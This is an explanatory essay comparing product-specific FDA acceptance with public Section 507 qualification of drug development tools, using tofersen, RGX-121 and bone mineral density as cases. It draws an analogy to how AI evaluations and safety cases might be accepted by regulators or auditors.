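# Product-specific acceptance and public qualification of drug development tools, and what they suggest for AI evaluations

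## The two routes to regulatory acceptance, and what a safety case is

A drug development tool is a biomarker, a clinical outcome assessment or another method that produces evidence about drugs. A new tool can enter regulatory use in the United States in two ways. The first is product-specific acceptance, in which a drug's developer persuades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, to accept the tool inside the application for that one drug. The second is public qualification, in which a company, a university or a consortium asks the FDA for a published decision that any developer may rely on the tool for a stated purpose.

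Companies that build AI models are starting to face a similar choice. They offer test results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and someone has to decide how strong that evidence is. Drug regulators have made such decisions for decades, and have had a statute for them since 2016, so drug regulation comes first.

### Biomarkers, outcomes and endpoints

A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a biological process, a disease or a response to treatment. One example is LDL cholesterol, the "bad" cholesterol on a routine blood test. A clinical outcome assessment measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, for example through a questionnaire on which patients rate their own pain. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a clinical outcome assessment is based on a report by the patient, a clinician or another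 observer, or on the patient's performance on a task. A biomarker is based on an objective measurement such as a blood test or a scan.

An endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge whether a drug works in a trial. For a drug against stroke, the obvious endpoint is how many patients have strokes. But strokes can take a very long time to accumulate, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a biomarker that takes the place of the clinical benefit they expect it to predict. Systolic blood pressure is the standard example. Many trials of various drugs showed that lowering it reduces the risk of stroke, so a sponsor (the company or body that develops a drug and applies for its approval) can now run a smaller and faster trial that measures blood pressure instead. Surrogate endpoints were the basis for 45 per cent of the FDA's new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012.

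The FDA classifies surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. It calls a surrogate "validated" when clinical data strongly support its prediction of benefit, which lets it support ordinary approval. It calls one "reasonably likely" to predict benefit when the biological or epidemiological rationale is strong but the clinical data fall short. These surrogates can support accelerated approval, a faster path for serious diseases, and further data after approval should show whether the prediction holds. "Candidate" surrogates are still under study.

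A trial with a surrogate endpoint therefore relies on two claims, that the drug lowers blood pressure and that lower blood pressure means fewer strokes. The trial tests only the first. The second is, at least on its face, the same for every company that makes this kind of drug, which is why one might want to settle it once for all of them.

How broadly a tool can be accepted depends on its context of use, a precise statement of what the tool is used for, in whom, and for which decision. The FDA's *Context of Use* recommends a short statement that gives the biomarker's category and then its use in drug development. Some of these statements are very narrow. One of the agency's examples is a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced changes in the kidney tubules of male rats. Another, from the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2026), is for glutamate dehydrogenase,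 an enzyme in the blood that can indicate liver damage. Investigators are to use it alongside the standard liver tests in trial participants whose results on those tests are high because of muscle injury, when they suspect that the drug may also be harming the liver. The statement ends with a warning that nobody has studied the enzyme in people who already have liver disease.

### Acceptance within one drug's application

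The sponsor begins by writing the measure into its trial plans, which it files with the FDA before it tests the drug in people. If the measure is a biomarker that has never been the main basis for an approval in that setting, the FDA wants to discuss it early and offers a Type C meeting for this purpose. The sponsor should bring a complete background package, including preliminary clinical results showing that the biomarker responds to the drug at tolerable doses. The two sides then discuss whether the biomarker could serve as the trial's main measure of benefit, what is still unknown about it, and how to find out. The sponsor may well need to run more studies after the meeting.

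A review division, the part of the FDA that reviews drug applications in one disease area, assesses the measure as part of its review of the drug. For a novel biomarker, the FDA's *Pathways for Biomarker Integration in Drug Development* makes the drug's developer responsible for every aspect of the biomarker's development. Whether a surrogate is acceptable depends partly on the disease, the patients in the trial, the way the drug works and the treatments already available, according to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.

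If the drug wins approval, the measure appears in the approval documents as part of the evidence for the decision, and it may support claims on the drug's label. The FDA also lists surrogate endpoints from past approvals in its public table, which it updates every six months. Each entry gives the disease, the patient population, the surrogate, the type of approval and the drug's mechanism. For people with HIV, an undetectable level of the virus's RNA in the blood can support ordinary approval of an antiviral. For early Alzheimer's disease, a reduction in amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain) can support accelerated approval of monoclonal antibodies. The entry for blood pressure in hypertension is marked "mechanism agnostic", which means that it has been used for drugs with many different mechanisms.

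The FDA describes the table as a starting point for discussion with a review division, which still decides case by case whether a sponsor can use a listed endpoint. The agency also removes endpoints that it no longer accepts, for example after later trials failed to show the benefit that the surrogate was supposed to predict. A few entries are endpoints that have not supported a drug approval but that the agency expects could be suitable.

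The FDA says the "most common pathway" for biomarkers is use within a specific drug's development programme, though it gives no figure. If new information suggests that a biomarker could be useful for other drugs, the agency may mention the biomarker in guidance or in an approved label. None of this makes the biomarker qualified, and according to the FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program*, even one that has supported claims on a drug's label must go through the formal programme to count as qualified.

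### Public qualification

Before that programme existed, a biomarker had no direct route to general acceptance. According to *Biomarker Qualification*, a set of slides Walton prepared as an FDA official, either a sponsor got a biomarker accepted for its own drug, or the biomarker came into general use very slowly, as experience built up from uncoordinated studies. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, described the problem with biomarkers in a 2016 video quoted by AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service: "there's really no one in charge of developing them."

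The FDA proposed a remedy in reports of 2004 and 2006 and for years ran a qualification programme on its own initiative. Congress put the programme into law in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added Section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 507 appears in the U.S. Code as *Qualification of drug development tools* (21 U.S.C. 357). The applicant, which the statute calls a requestor, can be a drug sponsor, a research consortium or another entity. It makes three submissions, and the FDA's guidance, *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), describes what belongs in each.

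**Letter of intent.** The requestor describes the tool, the need it would meet in drug development, the proposed context of use and the scientific rationale. In its 2026 outline for biomarkers, the FDA allows one context of use per letter, in no more than 500 characters. It also asks for a diagram of how investigators would act on the result, including cut-off values, and a timeline of the whole project. The FDA aims to answer within three months.

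**Qualification plan.** If the FDA accepts the letter, the requestor describes the data it already has, the gaps in them, and the studies and analyses it plans to fill them with. The agency aims to respond within six months. Its reply specifies the data it will want to see at the end, so the requestor learns at this stage what the project will cost.

The requestor then submits the full qualification package, which contains the study protocols and reports, analysis plans and statistical programs. It also contains data on each individual subject, unless the FDA has agreed to accept summaries. The FDA aims to decide within ten months. It can qualify the tool for the proposed context of use, qualify it for a modified one, or refuse.

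At each stage, the FDA first checks that the submission is complete. Subject matter experts, who may include outsiders, then review it in depth, and a committee of FDA scientists and senior medical officers decides whether to accept it. A requestor refused at the first or second stage can revise and resubmit, but cannot move to the next stage without an acceptance. The three review targets add up to 19 months. A project takes longer than that, because the targets exclude the time before the FDA declares each submission reviewable and the time between stages, when the requestor runs its studies.

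**Published decision.** According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process*, when the agency qualifies a tool it posts the decision on its website with an executive summary and redacted reviews. A sponsor that stays within the context of use can then apply the tool without refiling the supporting evidence, which Walton described as the main attraction. The decision covers the biomarker but not a particular assay, so a later sponsor may measure the biomarker with a different assay if it can show that the assay performs much like the original.

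### What Section 507 allows, and what it leaves alone

The statute's central provision lets any person use a qualified tool, within its context of use, to support or obtain approval of a drug or biological product, including accelerated approval, or to support the testing of one still under investigation. The requestor gets no exclusive right under this provision, so a competitor that contributed nothing can use the tool on the same terms. The FDA may withdraw or modify a qualification if the tool turns out not to be appropriate for its context of use, for instance because new information undermines the original evidence. The requestor can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect.

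Congress attached a good deal of publicity to all this. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must post and regularly update:

- the stage that each submission has reached, the date it got there, and whether outside experts took part;
- the submissions themselves, including the data and evidence in them;
- its formal decisions, its summary reviews, and any withdrawal or modification;
- a list of all qualified tools, and a list of the surrogate endpoints behind drug approvals.

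The FDA publishes information about a tool well before deciding whether to qualify it. If the tool fails, the submission and the FDA's refusal appear on a public website, and if the requestor gives up halfway, the record of the project stays there. Confidential commercial information and trade secrets in a drug application remain protected, and a 2019 amendment lets the agency withhold details with a significant potential to affect national security when a tool may support countermeasures or products for epidemics. The list of surrogate endpoints, which is the reason the surrogate endpoint table exists, differs from the other published items because it covers endpoints that the FDA accepted for particular drugs, whether or not anyone qualified them.

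The statute contains little else about tools that nobody has qualified. Its rule of construction, a clause on how to read the rest, provides that the section does not change the standards of evidence a drug must meet, including the requirement of "substantial evidence" that it works, or limit the FDA's power to approve products. So a division can approve a drug on an unqualified measure just as it could before 2016, and a sponsor with a qualified measure still has to show that its own drug works.

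The FDA's 2020 guidance states that seeking qualification is voluntary. It allows a sponsor to use an unqualified tool, or one qualified for another purpose, when the tool is scientifically appropriate for that application and the review division agrees. This agreement does not qualify the tool. Most sponsors do not go on to seek qualification, and Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, describes the FDA's biomarker qualification programme as under-resourced and under-used.

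The FDA also offers two kinds of encouragement that an outsider could mistake for acceptance. A Letter of Support only gives the agency's view of a biomarker's potential and encourages further study, without implying qualification, according to the FDA's *Letter of Support (LOS)*. The FDA's *Critical Path Innovation Meetings (CPIM)* describes these meetings as general scientific discussions that bind neither side, concern no particular drug and allow no in-depth review of data.

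### AI evaluations and safety cases

An AI evaluation is a test procedure that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model several hundred questions about laboratory technique, or give it access to a practice computer network and see whether it can break in. The score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing power. If they make too little effort, a capable model can look harmless. When developers release a model, they usually report these results in a system card, a document that sets out the model's test results and safety findings.

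A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card, by contrast, can simply list results. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and railways long before anyone thought of writing one for an AI model. Narrower claims support the argument's main claim, and evidence supports the narrower claims. This structure is meant to help critics find the weak step.

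A developer may have to show that its new model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. It might argue that amateurs fail at the practical laboratory steps, that the model cannot guide them through those steps, and that a low score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting proves the model cannot. The score applies only to this model, but every developer that uses the test needs to know whether a low score really means that a model cannot help. Drug developers face the same problem with blood pressure and stroke. A company can show that its drug lowers blood pressure, but someone still has to establish what that predicts about the risk of stroke. A context of use for the troubleshooting test would likewise have to specify the kind of model, the amount of elicitation and the decision that the score may inform.

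Whoever accepts this safety case, whether a regulator, an outside auditor or the developer's own management, also accepts the test. That acceptance may cover only one developer's argument about one model, just as a review division may agree to an endpoint for a single drug. Alternatively, a public body could decide that all developers may rely on the test within a stated context of use, and publish its reasons.

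## The case for accepting a measurement within one drug's application

A sponsor usually needs a new biomarker for one drug, in time for one set of trials. It gains little from a ruling that would also let its competitors use the biomarker. FDA reviewers also have a reason to favour product-specific acceptance, because they often cannot tell what a change in a biomarker means for patients without knowing which drug caused it.

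### What a sponsor gains

Few sponsors can pause a drug programme to wait for a biomarker to be qualified. A sponsor that seeks acceptance of the biomarker only within its own drug's application measures it in patients who are already taking the drug, discusses it at meetings the sponsor would hold with the FDA anyway, and gets a final answer when the FDA decides on the drug. If the drug fails in an early trial, the sponsor can drop the biomarker too. The sponsor also has to justify only one use in one group of patients, which normally takes less evidence than qualification does.

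Most biomarkers in drug trials do not need a regulator's acceptance. Ann Mongan, who directs translational research at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, says in *The slow march of clinical biomarkers to become surrogate endpoints* (Fattorini, 2026) that this is true of more than 90 per cent of the biomarkers her company uses in clinical development. The company uses them to learn how a drug behaves in the body and to decide what to change next. Regulators take an interest when a biomarker becomes an endpoint or determines which patients should receive the drug.

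Sponsors also care about confidentiality. Their data normally stay private while the FDA reviews a drug application, unlike the data in a qualification project. Early biomarker results can show a competitor which mechanism a company is pursuing and how well the work is going. *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a July 2026 policy roadmap from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, reports that companies list competitive concerns among the constraints that the FDA cannot remove for them. They also mention data ownership, patient privacy and the limits of patients' consent.

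The protection is incomplete. If the FDA takes an application to a public advisory committee, it publishes much of the evidence before making its decision, and it posts its reviews after an approval. But by then the sponsor is close to selling the drug, and a competitor that learns from the data may be years behind.

### Why reviewers want to see the drug

A biomarker can predict how patients will fare and still be a poor surrogate endpoint. Raising HDL, traditionally regarded as the "good" cholesterol, did not consistently lower the risk of heart disease, as Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. They distinguish biological validation, which shows that a biomarker plays a part in the disease and correlates with patients' outcomes, from regulatory validation, which requires clinical trials showing that a treatment's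 effect on the biomarker fully captures its effect on the clinical outcome.

The condition for regulatory validation refers to a treatment, so the same biomarker can meet it for one drug and fail it for another. Suppose a disease releases a protein into the blood. One drug may lower the protein by slowing the disease, and another by helping the body clear the protein while the disease continues. A review division can investigate how a drug lowers the protein because it has the drug's animal studies, dosing data and side effects along with the biomarker results. Anyone who qualifies a surrogate for general use has to consider drugs that don't exist yet.

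In the FDA training module *Pathways for Using Biomarkers in Drug Development*, the agency's Chris Leptak gives EGFR status in lung cancer as an example of a biomarker accepted through a drug application. EGFR is a cell-surface receptor that helps control cell growth, and some lung tumours carry mutations in its gene. A test for these mutations predicts which patients are likely to respond to drugs that target EGFR, so it makes sense to assess the test together with those drugs. Leptak's example of a qualified biomarker is total kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease, which helps predict how a patient's disease will progress, whatever drug a sponsor wants to try. He adds that the right route is not always clear, particularly early in development.

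Judging the drug and the biomarker together can also leave a gap in the evidence. For 24 of 35 approvals of cancer drugs whose labels require a genetic test, every clinical study had enrolled only patients with the marker. The FDA could reasonably approve the drugs on this evidence, since such studies can show that a drug works in those patients. But they leave open whether it also works in patients without the marker, so measuring how well the marker separates responders from non-responders would require a different trial.

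Reviewers also want to keep their freedom of judgement. Pink Sheet's *'No Simple Formula'* reports on a National Academies meeting where Peter Stein, then director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, tried to explain how the agency decides that a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict benefit. He described a complex decision that depends on the case, and partly on the consequences of being wrong. For a fatal disease with no treatment, reviewers may accept a surrogate that they would refuse for a mild chronic condition, where patients have other drugs and can wait for a longer trial.

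Regulators may accept one company's biomarker but not another's that seems similar because the context of use, the disease, the drug's mechanism, the evidence or the risk attached to the decision differs. Sponsors can see this as inconsistency, but regulators who spoke to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy cautioned against that reading. The resulting roadmap therefore asks for clearer expectations while preserving the FDA's flexibility to judge each case.

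The caution is reasonable, but the FDA could use it to justify almost any pair of decisions. Outsiders can check such a justification only if the agency explains its reasoning in both cases, and some outside panellists at Stein's meeting said it needed to explain more. The roadmap recommends publishing case examples, including accelerated approvals where later trials did not confirm the benefit. It also suggests that the FDA explain how earlier acceptance of a biomarker affects the next application.

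### How common the route is

Several counts of approvals indicate how often biomarkers enter regulatory use through drug applications. The broadest covers new drugs approved between 2015 and 2019, and is based on a search of their approval documents for "biomarker" and "marker", excluding irrelevant hits such as colour markers and suggestions from the agency. On average, 59 per cent of approvals by the FDA and 69 per cent of those by the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, involved at least one biomarker at some stage of development. Biomarkers were rare in the European approvals of antibacterial drugs and common in those of drugs for cancer, diabetes and HIV.

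This method counts a biomarker that helped to choose a dose the same as one that showed the drug worked. Drug labels give a narrower count of biomarkers that matter to a drug's use. *Pharmacogenomic Biomarkers in US FDA-Approved Drug Labels (2000–2020)* lists 258 distinct drug-biomarker pairs, just over half of them for cancer drugs. Most involve genetic markers like EGFR status. The yearly number of pairs rose from 3 in 2000 to 35 in 2019.

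Other counts cover only endpoints, where a mistake about the biomarker does the most damage. According to *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials of novel therapeutics*, 49 per cent of the pivotal trials (the main trials behind an approval) for new drug uses approved between 2002 and 2012 had a surrogate as their primary endpoint. The share is higher in cancer. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* reports that 55 of the 83 cancer uses the FDA approved between 2009 and 2014, or 66 per cent, were approved on the basis of a surrogate. The surrogate was response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) for 31 of these uses and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) for the other 24.

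*FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* reports the longest series, in which the FDA relied on surrogates about 194 times to approve cancer drugs from 1992 to 2019. It cautions that some label updates from before 2006 are not public. *Informed decision‐making* adds that these approvals covered 132 drugs and that only 89 of the approvals, or 46 per cent, were accelerated. The rest were ordinary approvals, which usually carry no obligation to confirm the benefit later.

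Public qualification has produced far fewer results. By February 2020 the FDA had qualified eight biomarkers or panels of biomarkers, three of them for use in animal studies. The eight were used to detect organ damage, diagnose an infection, predict the course of a disease or monitor patients in malaria studies. None was a surrogate endpoint, so none of the 194 cancer approvals could have relied on a qualified surrogate. The programme began in 2007, and in April 2026 Fattorini put the number of biomarkers qualified for clinical use at six.

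The 194 are approvals and the six are tools, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly. A single tool can support dozens of approvals, as response rate has. About a third of the 194, or roughly 65, were the first use of a surrogate in a particular type of cancer, and even those were often familiar endpoints in a new setting. A count of approvals also doesn't distinguish a biomarker that a division accepted for the first time from an endpoint such as blood pressure, which has such a long record that a sponsor hardly has to argue for it.

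The counts also leave out failures, because a list of approvals doesn't include surrogates that sponsors dropped after a discouraging meeting or drugs that the FDA refused. The figures therefore show that sponsors often use this route, but not how likely a sponsor is to succeed with a new biomarker.

They also don't show that the FDA was right to accept the surrogates it did. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* reports that when a surrogate was new to a type of cancer, its association with overall survival was often weak or absent. This undercuts the argument from case-specific judgement, which depends on reviewers using their freedom to examine the evidence more closely. A defender can reply that there may still be a good reason to accept a surrogate for a particular drug, even if the correlation across past trials is weak. But the defender has to identify such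 a reason in each case, and the FDA's handling of tofersen is a good place to look for one.

### Tofersen and neurofilament light chain

Tofersen is a drug for a rare inherited form of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Most people with ALS die of respiratory failure within three to five years of their first symptoms. Fewer than 500 people in the United States have this inherited form, in which mutations in the SOD1 gene are thought to produce a toxic protein. Tofersen binds to the genetic message for the protein so that the body makes less of it. Doctors inject the drug into the fluid around the spinal cord.

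The drug's developer, Biogen, ran a 28-week trial that randomly assigned 108 adults to tofersen or placebo in a 2:1 ratio. The primary endpoint was a clinical outcome assessment that used a scale to rate how well patients function. The planned main analysis covered patients whose disease was progressing fast. In its briefing document for the advisory committee, the FDA (2023) reported a difference of 1.2 points in tofersen's favour (95 per cent confidence interval -3.2 to 5.5, p = 0.97), so the trial gave practically no evidence that the drug helped. The secondary measures of breathing, strength and survival showed no statistically significant difference either.

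The biomarker results were very different. The amount of SOD1 protein in the spinal fluid fell by 38 per cent relative to placebo, a sign that the drug was doing what Biogen designed it to do. Neurofilament light chain (NfL), a protein that damaged nerve fibres release into the blood, fell by 55 per cent in patients on tofersen and rose by 12 per cent in those on placebo.

Could a fall in NfL stand in for the clinical benefit that the trial had failed to show? The FDA's staff assembled an argument from several kinds of evidence:

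- The drug acts on the presumed cause of the disease, at a point before the nerve damage occurs.
- NfL is much higher in people with ALS, and its level helps to predict how fast the disease will progress. Most of the research on this had matured after Biogen designed the trial.
- Among treated patients, larger falls in NfL went with slower decline on the rating scale. A further analysis by Biogen, which tried to separate cause from correlation, pointed the same way.
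- When patients on placebo switched to tofersen in an extension study, their NfL fell by 44 per cent, and their decline then appeared to slow.

The staff acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. Biogen had chosen several of these analyses after seeing the data, and the statistical models carried uncertainty. In the extension study, the planned analyses favoured tofersen but did not reach statistical significance, and the estimated effect on the risk of death went in opposite directions in two overlapping groups of patients. The fall in NfL, however, was consistent regardless of patients' sex, how long they had had symptoms and whether they took other ALS drugs, as *Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development* notes.

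On 22 March 2023, the FDA asked its advisory committee to vote on two questions. The first was whether the fall in NfL in patients on tofersen was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit for people with this form of ALS. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), all nine members voted yes. The second was whether the clinical data, with support from the biomarkers, gave convincing evidence that tofersen works. Three voted yes, five no, and one abstained. Members who voted no cited the failed trial, and a couple of them said the evidence was good enough for accelerated approval but not for ordinary approval.

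Many members also gave weight to the rarity of the disease, which would have made another placebo-controlled trial infeasible. In 2023, the FDA granted tofersen (Qalsody) accelerated approval based on the reduction in NfL.

NfL probably would not have got this far through public qualification in the same time. The members voted on one drug with a known target, for a disease whose cause no other available treatment addressed. They did not have to decide whether every drug that lowers NfL helps every patient with ALS. The case for product-specific acceptance is strongest when, as here, patients are dying and the general claim is still unproven.

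But the same freedom let NfL go from a secondary measurement to the basis for approval after the trial had failed on its clinical endpoint. A company with a failed trial has a strong incentive to look for a biomarker that changed. The NfL result is unlikely to be a chance finding, because it was large and fitted what researchers already knew about the drug and the disease. But it does not show whether the drug helps patients live longer or function better.

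The approval did not qualify NfL. *Fluid biomarkers for neurodegenerative diseases*, a review from December 2025, lists tofersen among the drugs whose approval relied on "well-documented but still unapproved biomarkers". Outside ALS, the FDA has issued a letter of support for NfL as an exploratory biomarker in early trials for progressive multiple sclerosis. It has also accepted a letter of intent to qualify NfL for trials in familial frontotemporal dementia, an inherited brain disease, according to Alzforum's *Neurofilament Light Clears First Hurdle as Bona Fide FTD Biomarker*. The main aim there is to identify mutation carriers who are about to develop symptoms, so even a successful qualification would not make NfL a surrogate endpoint for ALS. Another company, Clene, has planned to use NfL data in its own application for an ALS drug, according to ALS News Today's *Clene plans CNM-Au8 filing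 for accelerated approval in ALS*.

### A refusal at the end

The biotechnology company Regenxbio had less success with RGX-121, a gene therapy for mucopolysaccharidosis II, or Hunter syndrome. People with this inherited disease lack an enzyme that breaks down certain long sugar molecules, which then build up in the body and, in severe cases, damage the brain. The proposed surrogate was the level of D2S6, a fragment of one of these molecules (heparan sulfate), in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. This surrogate is plausible because a therapy that restores the missing enzyme should reduce the build-up.

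In February 2026 the FDA sent Regenxbio a complete response letter, which means the agency will not approve the application in its present form. Fattorini reports that the FDA objected to D2S6 as a surrogate for predicting clinical benefit. The letter also raised other problems, so this objection may not have been the only reason for the decision.

A sponsor that hears this objection at the end has already treated its patients and built its application around the surrogate. It may have to keep following the patients until clinical outcomes appear, or run another trial, which is slow and expensive when few people have the disease. If the FDA had rejected the surrogate at the start, the sponsor could have chosen a different endpoint. Deciding on the biomarker and the drug together is convenient, but it creates a risk that rejecting the biomarker will also block the drug's approval.

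Early meetings with the FDA reduce this risk, but they cannot settle whether future results will be convincing. Companies also told the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy that feedback is not always early or specific enough. Companies may have to choose an assay, an endpoint and a trial design before the evidence for the biomarker is mature.

A programme can also outlast the people who gave the early advice. Vinay Prasad, who has criticised the use of biomarker endpoints for accelerated approval, twice became head of the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies and twice left, all within about a year. That does not show that his views decided the RGX-121 case. Mongan expects scientific evidence to prevail whoever runs the agency, and notes that companies also apply to regulators in other countries. But a small company with one drug and limited cash may not be able to wait for the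 evidence to prevail.

Even after a refusal, a sponsor may not know what to fix. The FDA may doubt that the biomarker predicts benefit, or it may accept the biomarker but think the drug did not change it enough or for long enough. The roadmap recommends that the agency clearly separate these two objections. The first requires the sponsor to find another endpoint or better evidence for the original one, while the second may require a higher dose or a better drug.

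## The case for qualifying a tool publicly for every developer

After the FDA refused Regenxbio's gene therapy, any other company working on Hunter syndrome still had to find out whether a fall in D2S6 means that patients will do better. It would have to use its own patients and money to do so, unless Regenxbio chose to share its data. Supporters of public qualification want to settle questions like this once, with data from everyone who has them, before any single drug depends on the answer.

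### Why settle the question once

The fullest recent statement of this position is *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from Friends of Cancer Research, a Washington advocacy organisation. The paper's working group included Klaus Romero of the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that brings companies together to develop shared tools, and staff from Amgen, Biogen, Genentech and AstraZeneca. The paper is very critical of the current programme, but the criticism comes largely from people who would like to use it.

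Validating a surrogate endpoint usually takes more evidence than one company has. To find out whether a biomarker predicts benefit, researchers compare many trials and check whether the drugs that changed the biomarker most also helped patients most. A company with one drug has only a trial or two to contribute. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the programme by staff of Friends of Cancer Research, gives the example of circulating tumour DNA, the DNA fragments that a cancer sheds into the blood. It could help in trials of many cancer drugs, but validating it typically takes pooled data from several sponsors.

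Without qualification, each sponsor also has to make its own case for a tool, and FDA staff review similar arguments repeatedly. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on data science and AI in the FDA's drug centre, says in Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* that she saw the same errors in submission after submission, and that a strong qualification programme could have solved them. Settling questions about the tool in advance would let reviewers spend their time on the drug.

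Qualification matters most to groups without a drug of their own, such as patient groups and universities. They can't use the product-specific route because they have no application to put the biomarker in. Yet these groups often develop biomarkers. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* reports that Allyson Berent of the Foundation for Angelman Syndrome Therapeutics told an FDA workshop on rare diseases that patient groups often bear the cost of advancing new biomarkers because companies don't share the data they collect. Angelman syndrome is a rare genetic disorder of the nervous system, and few companies would develop a biomarker for it unless they already had a drug to test.

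Knowledge about a biomarker can also be lost when a drug fails, because the company may file its results away and leave the next company to start from nothing. Friends of Cancer Research points out that a failed trial can unfairly discredit a biomarker when the fault lay in the trial's design, the choice of patients or a poor assay. A public project should leave a record that others can check.

In practice, the public record is incomplete. According to a Friends of Cancer Research white paper, nobody systematically captures the lessons from failed and withdrawn qualification projects, among others. Section 507 requires the FDA to post submissions, but Friends of Cancer Research wants the agency to post them more fully and quickly, along with its questions to requestors and their answers. A later requestor would probably learn more from these exchanges than from the final decision.

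Reviewers can still object that one biomarker may mean different things with different drugs, and pooled data are the best way to test that objection. A single application covers one drug, while fifty trials of different drugs can show whether the biomarker predicts benefit for all of them or only for some. Bone mineral density is the only surrogate endpoint that has been tested this way and qualified.

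### Bone mineral density

Osteoporosis weakens bones until they break easily. It affects more than 10 million people in the United States, and about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Doctors diagnose it by measuring bone mineral density (BMD) with a scan called dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA). They have used BMD routinely since the 1980s.

Drug companies, however, had to count fractures. Fractures are infrequent even in people with osteoporosis, and a new drug has to improve on treatments that already prevent some of them. A phase 3 trial (the large, late trial that supports approval) typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often runs for three to five years or more, and costs more than $500 million, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* by IFP, an American innovation policy think tank. Dennis Black, a researcher who helped lead the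 BMD project, says in AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials* that developing new treatments had become "just not feasible for drug companies".

BMD was the obvious replacement, but it had already failed once, in a well-known trial where fluoride raised patients' bone density without reducing their fractures. Later studies found that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone mineral, which makes bone denser but more brittle. The trial's result damaged BMD's standing with regulators in the 1990s. Anyone who wanted to qualify BMD for every developer would have to show that fluoride was an exception.

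In 2013, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School and an international group of academics started the Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint, or SABRE. *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), a press release from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, describes SABRE as a partnership initiated by the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. Almost every osteoporosis trial had measured both BMD and fractures, so the researchers did not need to run a new one. They planned to collect the existing data and analyse it together.

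Collecting the data was the hard part because the results were scattered across companies and research groups, each with its own legal requirements. Some datasets had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, so the team had to work out who owned them. Companies were generally willing to cooperate, but the transfers were slow. The team eventually gathered data from 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. It did this with about $2 million over more than a decade. Most of the money came from companies, with small grants from other sources, including the National Dairy Council. The academics fitted the work around their teaching, research and patients.

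The analysis measured how closely a drug's effect on BMD matched its effect on fracture risk across the trials. The result was expressed as R², which runs from 0 (BMD accounts for none of the variation in fracture reduction between trials) to 1 (it accounts for all of it). For spine fractures, and separately for fractures elsewhere, at least one measure of BMD had an R² above 0.65, a level that researchers often cite as the mark of a strong surrogate.

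An R² of 0.65 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so two drugs with the same effect on BMD could still differ somewhat in how many fractures they prevent. But the result is far better than the weak or absent correlations behind many cancer surrogates the FDA has accepted.

The team also addressed the problem fluoride had raised. Vilaca, Lui and Schini (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, report that the findings apply to drugs with different mechanisms and to trials with different designs. Nearly all osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate new bone to form. Fluoride did neither, and IFP argues that a similar compound would not reach patients today, because companies must first show in animals that the denser bone is also stronger. Most of the evidence would still not cover a drug that acted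 on bone in a third way, so reviewers would have good reason to look at its mechanism before relying on BMD.

SABRE submitted its letter of intent to the FDA in 2018. The FDA accepted the qualification plan in 2022 and announced in March 2024 that it would decide by January 2025. It decided on 19 December 2025, nearly a year late, about seven years after the letter of intent and twelve years after the project began.

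The FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip BMD, measured by DXA, between the start of treatment and 24 months. Developers may use it in place of fractures in phase 3 trials of treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It is a validated surrogate, the strongest of the FDA's three classes. The decision does not cover men, although the same announcement gives their risk of an osteoporosis-related fracture after age 50 as one in four.

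In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) propose that a company compare the average change in hip BMD at 24 months on the drug with that on placebo, and judge from the difference whether the drug is likely to reduce fractures.

A company that could never have paid for a fracture trial might now manage a phase 3 programme with BMD as the endpoint. IFP estimates that a BMD trial would need 500 to 1,000 patients and could cost less than $100 million. It also expects the trial to take less than 18 months, which is too optimistic now that the FDA has settled on a 24-month measurement. Miranda Toledano, who runs the small company Entera Bio, told IFP that a fracture trial would be prohibitively expensive for a company of that size.

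Smaller trials can miss safety problems, a drawback that the cost figures leave out. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib in more than 16,000 women and found that it worked, but abandoned it because an analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. A trial of 1,000 women could easily have missed that risk. BMD can replace the count of fractures, but it doesn't measure stroke risk, so regulators may have to ask for more safety data from other sources. If they ask for a lot, some of the savings will disappear.

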